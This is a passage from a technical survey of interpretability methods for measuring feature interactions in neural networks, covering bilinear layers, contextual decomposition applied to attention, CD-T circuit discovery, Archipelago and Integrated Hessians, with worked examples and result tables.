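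### Stacking the layers and replacing softmax

A single bilinear layer creates only pairwise interactions. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked several such layers, so that three can combine up to eight inputs, and analysed the stack as a whole instead of layer by layer. On photographs of house numbers, networks with one to four layers were 83.8% to 86.5% accurate, about two percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth. A purely linear model reached only 23%.

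In the three-layer network, about 90% of the strength in the first two layers came from multiplying inputs by a constant, which creates no interactions. Most of the interactions therefore arose in the last layer. NID's restriction to the first layer would be a serious mistake in such a network, although an ordinary ReLU network may work differently. Dooms and colleagues tested only small models and expect deeper ones to be harder to interpret.

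Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a version of attention without the softmax. It computes two query-key scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them:

$$z_i = \sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)(q'_i\cdot k'_j)\,v_j$$

Each term is a product of five quantities that depend linearly on the input, so the layer is a polynomial with fixed coefficients. Without the softmax's division, each term involves only positions $i$ and $j$, so one layer can combine a word with each of the others separately but can't create an interaction among three words. Softmax attention can create such an interaction because every weight depends on all the scores.

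Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this design to compare networks from their weights. Their measure, *tensor similarity*, equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. This addresses Janizek and colleagues' objection that NID can score two networks differently even when they compute the same function.

In one test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small bilinear network to classify any house number with a black diamond in the corner as a 9, then measured how clearly each method separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Tensor similarity gave a separation of 0.24 without using any images. Comparing the raw weights gave 0.15, and comparing outputs on normal images gave 0.09. When they looked only at the weights behind the output for 9, tensor similarity gave 0.43. The test showed that the function had changed and which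 output was affected, but it did not identify the interacting pixels. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying their causes.

They also applied the measure to a two-layer language model with this kind of attention, and it distinguished stages of training that other measures did not. It is less certain whether larger models can work without softmax. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same error. Smaller versions did much worse, and Riggs's estimate of the true difference ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. The models also normalised their queries and keys, so they were not pure polynomials.

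The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability, including *TensorLens* and the bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues. *TensorLens* can describe an existing softmax transformer, but only for one input at a time. The interactions in bilinear layers hold for every input, but the network has to be built with those layers.

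## Contextual decomposition applied to attention (2019 to 2025)

Between 2019 and 2025, three research groups chose splitting rules for the operations that CD could not yet handle. Their rules differed mainly in whether they split only the values that the attention weights multiply or the weights as well.

### Averaging over other contexts

Jin and colleagues ran CD on the transformer BERT without decomposing the softmax, which hides any interaction that works through the attention weights. They got better results when they also did not decompose the divisor in layer normalisation for short phrases, assuming that a short phrase hardly affects it.

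Their main change was to the rule for activation functions, which lets the surrounding words affect CD's phrase part. Their alternative, *sampling and contextual decomposition* (SCD), averages over many possible surroundings:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is any activation function. Jin and colleagues obtained values of $\gamma$ by using a small language model to sample replacements for the words next to the phrase, then running the classifier on each altered sentence. In their main experiments, they replaced 10 neighbouring words and drew 20 samples.

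Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to a $\tanh$, and the sampled contexts contribute −2, 0 and 2. The phrase then changes the output by 0.202, 0.762 and 0.031, and SCD gives it the average, 0.332. CD's score depends on which of the three contexts the sentence contains:

| Context in the actual sentence | CD | SCD |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.482 | 0.332 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.332 |

SCD treats the products of gates in an LSTM the same way. It subtracts what the product would be without the phrase from the whole product, and averages the difference over the contexts. The phrase's contribution therefore includes its joint effects with other words, which the original CD puts in the remainder.

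*Sampling and occlusion* (SOC) applies the same idea without splitting activations. It runs the model twice on each altered sentence, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place, and averages the differences across sentences. With 20 samples, one score takes 40 runs. The method works on any architecture and needs no rule for softmax.

In an example with invented numbers, a model outputs −2 for "not interesting" and −1 when padding replaces "interesting". Occlusion alone scores the word at −1, the difference between the two outputs. If SOC samples "not", "very" and "quite" as the first word, the differences might be −1, 2.5 and 1.5. SOC averages them and scores "interesting" at 1, which better matches the word's usual meaning.

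To measure an interaction, Jin and colleagues subtract the scores of two parts from the score of the whole. With SOC, the result depends on what the sampled words do. Take the AND unit, which outputs 1 only when both features are present, and suppose the second feature is present in a share $p$ of the sampled contexts. The first feature then scores $p$, because it has an effect only in those contexts. If the same holds for the second feature, the interaction score is

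$$1 - p - p = 1 - 2p$$

The two-feature test gives 1. SOC gives 0 when $p$ is ½ and a negative number when $p$ is larger. This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the interaction score can still depend on the sampling even when the parts' scores do not depend on one sentence.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT as on their LSTMs, comparing word scores with a linear model's coefficients and phrase scores with human sentiment ratings. TACRED is a collection of sentences labelled with relations between people and organisations. The table gives the correlations for BERT:

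| Method | SST words | SST phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.697 | 0.798 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| GradSHAP, a gradient method | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.297 |
| Leave one out | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.378 | 0.765 |
| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.388 | 0.199 |
| CD with Singh and colleagues' rules | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.203 |
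| CD with the original rules | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.265 | 0.005 |

CD did much worse on BERT than on LSTMs. On SST words, its correlation fell from 0.623 to 0.233, and on TACRED it fell from 0.651 to almost zero. This may be because the LSTMs had one layer and BERT has twelve, so the effect of the context on the phrase part has more layers in which to build up.

The test also favours averaging, because a linear coefficient summarises a word's effect across many sentences, as SCD and SOC do. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reveal a model's average behaviour and describe the task as a global explanation problem. As in the LSTM tests, an accurate score for an unusual use of a word would count as an error. The table therefore shows that CD is poor at recovering the usual meaning of words from BERT, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from BERT's use of context.

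Another experiment shows how SOC and SCD differ from Direct Feed, which scores a phrase by feeding the model only that phrase. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with reversed labels. Its accuracy on sentences didn't change, but Direct Feed's word correlation fell to −0.38 and its phrase correlation to 0.09. For SCD and SOC, these correlations stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A model can behave differently on isolated words than on sentences, and a method that scores a phrase in isolation will then misdescribe its effect in a sentence.

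People who ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in the model also preferred the new methods. On BERT, SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP and Singh and colleagues' version of CD. On a relation-finding LSTM, SCD ranked significantly higher than CD and Direct Feed. Like the earlier trust experiment with ACD, this experiment measures whether explanations look sensible, which is easier to achieve with a method that reports a word's usual meaning.

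### A recurrent model with one attention head

An *attention head* is a self-attention computation with its own queries, keys and values. Transformer layers usually run several heads in parallel. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model, the Single Headed Attention RNN (SHA-RNN), which combines LSTM layers with one attention head, a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation. Because the SHA-RNN is built around an LSTM, it is easier to compare with an ordinary LSTM than a transformer is.

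They used Generalised Contextual Decomposition for the LSTM parts and added a rule for softmax:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector, divides by its spread, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned constant $\delta$. For this they used

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta$$

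Both rules compute the phrase part as if the remainder were zero. Kersten and colleagues wanted this strict separation to keep all information from the context out of the phrase part. The separation removes the dependence on context that Jin and colleagues had criticised, at least in these two operations.

But normalising the phrase part alone erases its size, as an earlier example showed, and this also affects interaction scores. Suppose one word contributes (0.01, −0.01) to a vector and the rest of the sentence contributes (3, −3). With a learned scale of 1, layer normalisation turns the total into (1, −1). It also turns each contribution into (1, −1) when applied to it separately:

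| Rule | The word | The rest | Both together | Whole minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise each part alone | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Divide by the true spread | (0.003, −0.003) | (0.997, −0.997) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The word supplies about 0.3% of the total, yet Kersten and colleagues' rule gives it as much credit as the rest of the sentence. The rule also produces an interaction as large as the whole output. This interaction matches the two-feature test with zero as the baseline, so the rule describes the layer correctly in that sense. The baseline is the problem, because a vector containing only the word's tiny contribution is unlike anything the layer normally receives, and the layer magnifies it a hundredfold.

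### Correct verbs, unexpected scores

Kersten and colleagues trained SHA-RNNs and LSTMs on English and Dutch Wikipedia text. They gave the models sentences such as "The boys at the car greet" and checked whether the correct verb form was more probable than the incorrect one. They used CD to score the subject's contribution to each verb form. They reasoned that if the model relies on the subject as a person would, "boys" should contribute more to "greet" than to "greets".

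For English plural subjects, the SHA-RNN chose the correct verb in 66% to 99% of sentences, depending on their structure. The subject contributed more to the correct verb in only 2% to 16%. The table gives percentages for one condition of each sentence structure:

| Example structure, plural subject | SHA-RNN correct | Expected SHA-RNN score | LSTM correct | Expected LSTM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
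| The boys greet | 99.3 | 11.7 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| The boys at the car greet | 82.5 | 8.8 | 93.3 | 54.6 |
| The boys at Pat greet | 66.2 | 14.5 | 52.3 | 12.5 |
| The boy greets and the mothers miss | 99.3 | 15.7 | 96.3 | 87.2 |
| The boys think that the mothers at the cars miss | 98.2 | 2.3 | 99.5 | 68.0 |

Random scores would favour the correct verb about half the time, so this pattern is not noise. For English singular subjects, the SHA-RNN's scores favoured the correct verb in 89% to 100% of sentences. CD gave the subject a larger contribution to the singular verb than to the plural verb, almost regardless of whether the subject was singular or plural.

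This could mean that CD splits the activations badly, or that the model really uses the subject in an unexpected way. The CD parts always add up to the model's output, so wherever the model predicts a plural verb but the subject's part favours the singular, the remainder must favour the plural. The sum alone can't show whether the model really uses the subject and the other words like this.

A constant preference in the subject's score would be enough to produce the whole pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CD gives these scores:

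| Subject | Contribution to "greets" | Contribution to "greet" | Plural minus singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| boys | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Changing "boy" to "boys" correctly moves the preference 1.1 towards the plural. If the remainder adds 1.0 towards the plural in every sentence, the totals are −0.6 and 0.5, and the model always chooses the correct verb. But the test compares the two verbs for one subject at a time, so it would mark every singular subject as correct and every plural subject as wrong. Whether a constant belongs to the phrase or the remainder is partly a convention, as with CD's treatment of biases. Comparing the scores of "boy" and "boys" would avoid the problem.

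Jumelet and colleagues had found that an LSTM preferred singular verbs by default, and they attributed this to its bias terms and initial state. Kersten and colleagues doubted that such a default explained their own results, because their models predicted both singular and plural verbs well. But high accuracy doesn't rule out a default. The earlier LSTM also chose most verbs correctly, because evidence from plural subjects overcame its preference.

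The comparison between models also leaves the cause uncertain. The LSTM needed none of the new attention rules and generally produced the expected scores more often, which suggests that the rules may be the cause. But it reached only 13% and 36% on two structures in the table, and the Dutch SHA-RNN, which used the same rules as the English one, reached 21% to 66% on plural subjects. The rules may therefore contribute to the result but do not guarantee it.

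Kersten and colleagues did not determine the cause and proposed comparing CD with Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP. If the methods agreed, an error specific to CD would be less likely. A stronger test would use a model whose way of choosing the verb is already known.

### CD-T scores components of the model

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) extended CD to full transformers in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* and called the result CD-T. CD usually measures how chosen words affect the output, while CD-T can measure how an attention head affects the output or another head. The aim is to find a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces most of its behaviour on a task.

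CD-T begins by splitting the head's activation. If $a_s(x)$ is the activation of head $s$ on input $x$ and $\mu_s$ is its average over a reference set, then

$$\beta_s = a_s(x) - \mu_s, \qquad \gamma_s = \mu_s$$

The "phrase part" is now the head's departure from its average. CD-T carries both parts forward to a chosen set of later components, the targets. If the phrase part there has $n$ entries in total, $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the head's score is their average size:

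$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{|b_1| + \cdots + |b_n|}{n}$$

The search works backwards:

1. It scores every head by its effect on the logits and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
2. It makes these heads the new targets and scores the heads before them.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the network.

In the 2024 paper, CD-T leaves the attention weights whole and splits only the values:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\gamma^v_j$$

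Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight with which position $i$ attends to position $j$. Hsu and colleagues noted that they could have split the weights too, but the simpler rule was easier to program and gave good results.

They tested CD-T on a BERT classifier that predicted a prostate cancer grade from pathology reports averaging 471 word pieces. A circuit of 30 heads, counting a head at each position separately, recovered 46.0% of the true class's logit. *Path patching*, which replaces a head's activation and reruns the model to measure the effect, recovered 41.9% with 18 heads. Random circuits of the same sizes recovered about 1%. The CD-T circuit was larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method chooses better heads. The gain in speed is clearer, since CD-T took 1 hour 52 minutes to build one level of the circuit and path patching took 3 hours 37 minutes. CD-T needs one pass per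 head, while path patching needs two.

The 2024 paper also used CD-T on words and phrases, with BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics. The phrases CD-T scored highest had the right sentiment, such as "a beautiful madness" and "the movie fails". Eleven graduate students used explanations to identify the better of two classifiers, one with some of its weights shuffled. They did better with CD-T than with SHAP or LIME, which approximates a model locally with a simpler one. Integrated Gradients worked about as well as CD-T on film reviews and better on news. But a phrase can get a high score just because its words are positive, so these tests do not show that CD-T measures interactions.

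### Splitting the attention weights

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, presented a revised CD-T, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. This version also splits the attention weights. Let $\beta^e$ and $\gamma^e$ be the phrase part and remainder of the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys. The phrase part of the weights is the softmax of $\beta^e$ alone, as in Kersten and colleagues' rule:

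$$\beta^a_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^e_i), \qquad \gamma^a_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^e_i+\gamma^e_i) - \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^e_i)$$

The paper does not print a rule for layer normalisation, although GPT-2 uses it in every layer.

A small example shows what the softmax rule does. Suppose a position attends to two tokens, as language models call the words or pieces of words they read. The attention scores are 0 and 4, and both come entirely from the remainder. The true weights are

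$$\mathrm{softmax}(0,4) = (0.018,\ 0.982)$$

The phrase's own scores are both 0, so their softmax is (0.5, 0.5). The rule therefore attributes a weight of 0.5 on each token to the phrase, although the phrase affected neither weight. For the first token, this is 28 times the actual weight. The remainder gets (−0.482, 0.482), so the two parts still add up exactly to the actual weights.

Averaging over the two orders in which the phrase and remainder can be added would avoid this. The phrase's scores are 0, so adding them changes nothing in either order, and the phrase's part of the weights would be 0. One would still have to decide where to assign the softmax's starting value, (0.5, 0.5).

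That decision matters once the weights multiply the values. Suppose the phrase supplies a value of 1 at the first token and every other value is 0. The head's output is then 0.018. If products of phrase and remainder go to the remainder, as in the original CD, the rules divide the output as follows:

| Rule for the weights | Phrase part of the output | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the weights whole | 0.018 | 0 |
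| Softmax of the phrase's scores alone | 0.5 | −0.482 |
| Average over orders, starting value treated as a bias | 0.5 | −0.482 |
| Average over orders, starting value given to the remainder | 0 | 0.018 |

A phrase part of 0.5 can be read as what the phrase would pass on if attention were equal, with the remainder reflecting its suppression by the context. CD treats an LSTM's forget gate in much the same way. But it would be badly misleading to read 0.5 as the amount this head actually received from the phrase. Averaging corrects the split of the weights, but it corrects the output only if the starting value is also assigned to the correct part.

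### Tests against circuits found by hand

The revised paper used three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand:

- In *indirect object identification*, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- In *greater-than*, it completes a range of years and has to choose an end year later than the start.
- In *docstring completion*, it predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

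The first two tasks used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the third used a four-layer attention-only model. Hsu and colleagues measured how well CD-T's ranking of heads matched the circuits found by hand. The AUC averaged 97%, meaning that a head in a circuit nearly always ranked above a head outside it. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the model's behaviour too much, took hours.

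Matching a hand-found circuit is different from reproducing the model's behaviour. To measure the latter, researchers keep only the circuit's heads active and replace the others with their average activations. These are the results for two of the tasks:

| Task and circuit | Task score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than: full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Greater-than: heads found by hand | 0.768 | 98.9% |
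| Greater-than: CD-T | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Docstring: full model | 3.661 | 100% |
| Docstring: 8 heads found by hand | 2.884 | 54% |
| Docstring: 11 heads, after adding three by hand | 3.524 | 66% |
| Docstring: CD-T, 9 heads | 3.235 | 57% |

The greater-than score is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. The docstring score is the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit of a wrong one. The full model scores 100% on docstrings because Hsu and colleagues used only examples that it answered correctly. CD-T's heads and those found by hand did almost equally well on greater-than, where the circuits kept all the feed-forward layers. On docstrings, CD-T's nine heads did better than the set of eight found by hand but worse than the set of eleven found by hand.

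For indirect object identification, Hsu and colleagues also looked at which heads CD-T found at each step. CD-T recovered several known groups of heads, including *name movers*, which copy the right name to the output. It missed one known head and highlighted others not mentioned in the original analysis. The rediscovery was not fully independent, because Hsu and colleagues partly followed the earlier researchers' choice of positions to search.

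These results concern which heads matter, not which words the model combines or whether two heads have a joint effect beyond the sum of their separate ones. A high AUC for heads therefore isn't evidence that CD-T can detect feature interactions. To test that, one would score two parts of a phrase separately and together, then compare the result with a known interaction.

### Adjustments that affect interactions

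CD-T's scores for attention heads tend to differ in size between layers, so Hsu and colleagues divide each score by the average for its layer. This makes the scores more useful for ranking heads across layers, but they no longer measure how much of the output each head supplied.

The other adjustment applies to entries whose phrase part and remainder have opposite signs. The two parts can grow very large while their sum stays small, which makes the calculation unstable over many steps. Hsu and colleagues therefore set one part to zero and give the other the sum.

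In a method for finding interactions, this would remove exactly what CD was designed to show. In the earlier "not good" example, the phrase parts were −0.10 for "not", 0.40 for "good" and −0.02 for both, which gives an interaction of −0.32. The remainders are 0.08 when the phrase is "not" and −0.42 when it is "good". In both cases the signs are opposite and the sum is −0.02. After the adjustment, each word scores either −0.02 or 0, depending on which part keeps the sum:

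$$-0.02 - \{0 \text{ or } {-0.02}\} - \{0 \text{ or } {-0.02}\}$$

The interaction is now between −0.02 and 0.02, and the negation has practically disappeared. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in GPT-2. But negation nearly always opposes another word's contribution, so opposite signs are likely to be common in the cases of most interest.

### Uses and criticisms in 2026

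Later work has used CD-T mainly to find circuits. One attraction is that it does not need paired prompts. Many other methods compare two versions of each prompt, such as one with the original names and one with the names changed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that different changes can lead to different circuits for the same task. They list contextual decomposition among the methods that avoid such pairs.

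CD-T, as Hsu and colleagues tested it, still depends on a baseline. It processes one prompt at a time, but it needs an average activation for each attention head, and they computed these averages from altered prompts. They used sentences with random names for the indirect object identification task and impossible ranges of years for the greater-than task. The choice of these prompts determines what counts as a departure from average.

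Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, raise this problem for ordinary text, where it is often unclear how to alter a sentence. They replaced the altered prompts with natural sentences, using equal numbers from each class so that the average would not be biased towards one answer.

Nur'aini and colleagues also criticised CD-T's use of absolute values, which can give a high score to a head that makes the correct answer less likely. Suppose there are two classes, and one head only adds 2 to the correct class's logit while another only adds 3 to the wrong class's logit. CD-T averages the absolute contributions, so it gives the first head a score of 1 and the second 1.5. They instead subtract the contribution to the wrong classes from the contribution to the correct one, which gives 2 and −3.

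Which score is better depends on the purpose. The circuit found by hand for indirect object identification includes *negative name movers*, heads that make the correct name less likely. A score based on absolute values can find these heads, which are part of how the model works. Nur'aini and colleagues, however, wanted heads that support the right answer, because they planned to retrain those heads for other languages.

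They applied their version to an instruction-trained Llama model with about a billion parameters, which classified the sentiment of Indonesian text. The circuit had 63 of the model's 512 heads on average:

| Heads | Accuracy kept when only these remain | Accuracy lost when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Lowest-scoring heads | 39.1% | 3.9% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% |

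Both columns are percentages of the full model's accuracy. The circuit's heads clearly mattered more than the others. The comparison does not include heads chosen by the original score, so it does not show how much the changes to CD-T helped.

Retraining only the circuit and the normalisation layers gave an average accuracy of 54.4% across four related languages, compared with 55.3% for retraining the whole model. It also preserved other abilities much better. Accuracy on a topic classification task was 69.3% after retraining the circuit and 12.2% after retraining everything. But retraining random heads outside the circuit gave 53.6% on the new languages and 64.3% on topics. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing only a small part of the model.

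Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, tested CD-T on indirect object identification with their own implementation, which uses approximations for some newer transformer designs. They compared it with ACDC and with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations. In the table, *patching* measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes its values from an altered prompt, and *ablation* measures how much survives when those values are set to zero. For both, 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

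| Method | Patching | Ablation | Share of known heads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% | 25 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% | 87 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 seconds |

The test confirms that CD-T is fast and can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Yet its top 15 components included none of the 15 known heads used for comparison, which seems to contradict the average AUC of 97%. The discrepancy arises largely because Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, while Seth and colleagues also included feed-forward layers, which took 12 of the 15 places and left only three for heads. The differences in implementation may explain more of it.

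Caution is also warranted in interpreting ACDC's low scores. The algorithm normally determines how many connections to keep, and Seth and colleagues attribute its poor result to forcing it to use a fixed number of components.

Neither study compared CD-T with every strong alternative. Hsu and colleagues left out EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on MIB, a benchmark for finding circuits. The same paper warns against treating a discovered circuit as the only explanation of a behaviour. In Seth and colleagues' study, for example, CD-T and EAP-IG both recovered most of the model's behaviour but ranked very different components highest.

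## Methods for any architecture and tests against known interactions (2018 to 2026)

A trained model can be run on altered inputs whatever layers it contains, so methods that rely only on such runs, or on the model's derivatives, apply to transformers as readily as to feed-forward networks. These methods usually need many runs and a decision about how to represent an absent feature.

### NID on a surrogate network

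NID's inventors first got around its restriction to feed-forward networks by training a second network that NID could read. They did this in Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations (MAHE, 2018) and again in *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020), which introduced two tools for advertising systems, MADEX and GLIDER. MADEX explains one prediction in three steps:

1. It switches off random sets of features and records the model's output each time.
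2. It trains a small feed-forward network to predict these outputs from the list of features that are switched on.
3. It applies NID to the small network.

GLIDER runs MADEX on many examples and counts how often each interaction appears. It then adds the most frequent interactions to a recommendation model as new features, each combining the values of the features that interact. According to the 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues, these new features improved the model's performance.

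The surrogate makes NID a local method. It also requires a baseline, which NID had avoided, because the first step must replace each absent feature with something. But since each feature is either on or off, its main effect cannot be curved, so one linear term per feature captures every main effect exactly. This removes one source of NID's false interactions.

However, NID can only find interactions that the surrogate has learned. Suppose a model outputs 1 when ten particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. If the sampling removes each word half the time, all ten words remain in one altered input out of 1,024 on average, and there is a 38% chance that the model never outputs 1 in 1,000 altered inputs. A surrogate that always outputs 0 would have an average squared error of about 0.001 but would explain none of the variation in the model's outputs. NID would correctly find no interaction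 in this surrogate, although the model combines ten words. The surrogate therefore has to explain a large share of the variation in the outputs, as well as have a low error.

### Archipelago

In 2020, Tsang and colleagues stopped using weights altogether. Their method, Archipelago, has one part that detects interactions (ArchDetect) and another that scores them (ArchAttribute). ArchDetect applies the two-feature test to each pair while holding all the other features in a fixed state $c$, called the context:

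$$\omega_{ij}(c) = \left(\frac{f(1,1;c) - f(1,0;c) - f(0,1;c) + f(0,0;c)}{h_i h_j}\right)^2$$

Here 1 means that a feature has its actual value and 0 that it has its baseline value. The numbers $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the distances between these values, which Tsang and colleagues set to 1 for text and images. The strength of the pair is the average over two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them absent:

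$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\big[\omega_{ij}(\text{all present}) + \omega_{ij}(\text{all absent})\big]$$

With $p$ features, this takes about $p^2 + p$ runs of the model, or 1,642 for 40 features, because most runs are used for several pairs. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups until no two groups share a feature. ArchAttribute scores each group by the change in output when only that group is present. Merging makes the result easy to display, but it turns the two pairs in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ into a triple, although the function has no three-way interaction.

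Using only two contexts saves a lot of computation but can miss interactions. For example, features 1 and 2 interact in $x_1x_2x_3(1-x_4)$ only when feature 3 is present and feature 4 is absent. Neither of ArchDetect's contexts meets this condition, so the pair gets a strength of zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that large interactions don't depend on such a mix of present and absent features, because a blank such as "_" has no meaning that could combine with real words. They checked this by adding contexts for BERT and the image classifier ResNet152. The first two contexts gave largely different interactions, while a third changed the list of top pairs much less. This supports the choice of contexts, though the third was random and could have missed rare mixtures.

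They tested ArchDetect on formulas with 40 features, each equal to 1 or −1. One formula was a sum of products and single features. The other three added patterns, functions that output 1 when a set of features has particular values and −1 otherwise. All but one of the patterns involved 20 features. The table gives the AUC for ranking pairs:

| Method | Products | Patterns (three formulas) |
|---|---|---|
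| ArchDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Shapley Taylor Interaction Index | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | not applicable |

The Shapley Interaction Index averages the two-feature test over all subsets of the other features, with weights like those of the Shapley value. The Shapley Taylor version changes the weights so that all the scores add up to the change in output.

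Tsang and colleagues designed the pattern formulas to suit ArchDetect's two contexts. A random combination of values has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a 20-feature pattern, so a method that samples combinations almost never encounters it. ArchDetect always checks the inputs where all features are present or all are absent, which is where these patterns occur. A network trained on random combinations would not learn the patterns either, so NID would have nothing to detect. The last column is therefore weak evidence against the other methods.

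### The comparison with sampling CD

Tsang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on SST and repeated the word and phrase correlation tests that Jin and colleagues had used for their two sampling methods, SCD and SOC. The results cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| SCD | 0.709 | 0.742 |
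| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| MAHE | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Shapley Taylor Interaction Index | 0.754 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | not applicable | 0.128 |

The reported results for other percentages are similar. ArchAttribute also did best on images, where its scores separated parts of the predicted object from other parts with an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.786 for Integrated Gradients.

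Methods do better on these tests when their scores match a phrase's usual sentiment. This favours ArchAttribute, which runs the model on the phrase with blanks everywhere else. Like Direct Feed, ArchAttribute cannot show how the phrase affected the model's output in its actual sentence. The tests also don't evaluate CD's interaction scores, because they compare scores for whole phrases.

The last two methods have low phrase correlations for a different reason. They measure departure from additivity, which can be positive even for pairs of negative words such as "bad" and "awful". Janizek and colleagues therefore objected that the comparison with their own method, Integrated Hessians, was faulty. They proved that ArchAttribute gives a Shapley value for a group instead of an interaction score. If a group does not interact with anything outside it, adding the group changes the output by the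 same amount whatever else is present, so every weighted average of these changes equals the ArchAttribute score. Janizek and colleagues considered ArchDetect the proper method to compare with Integrated Hessians.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians starts from Integrated Gradients, which gives feature $i$ the score

$$\varphi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + s(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

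Here $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline. The score is itself a differentiable function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again, to find how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x' + st(x - x'))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt$$

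The method evaluates the Hessian at many points between the baseline and the input, so it detects the interaction in XOR that Bayesian Group Expected Hessian misses. Janizek and colleagues replace the integrals with a sum over fewer than 300 points, and about 50 are often enough.

Integrated Hessians also satisfies a *completeness* rule:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The scores of all pairs and a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature add up to the change in output. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the feature's main effect, because it equals the feature's Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions with other features.

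To apply the formula to a trained ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\log\big(1 + e^{kz}\big)$$

The network needs no retraining. A larger $k$ keeps the curve closer to the ReLU, but the sum then needs more points. The paper's bound for a one-layer network grows with $k^2$. Smoothing can also weaken the interaction the method is meant to measure. For the AND unit, the two-feature test gives 0.86 instead of 1 at $k = 10$, and only 0.24 at $k = 1$.

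Three functions at the input (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), show how completeness affects the scores. The figures follow from the formulas but are not from the paper, and the interaction column adds $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$:

| Function | Two-feature test | Interaction | Main effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
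| AND unit with very slight smoothing | 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
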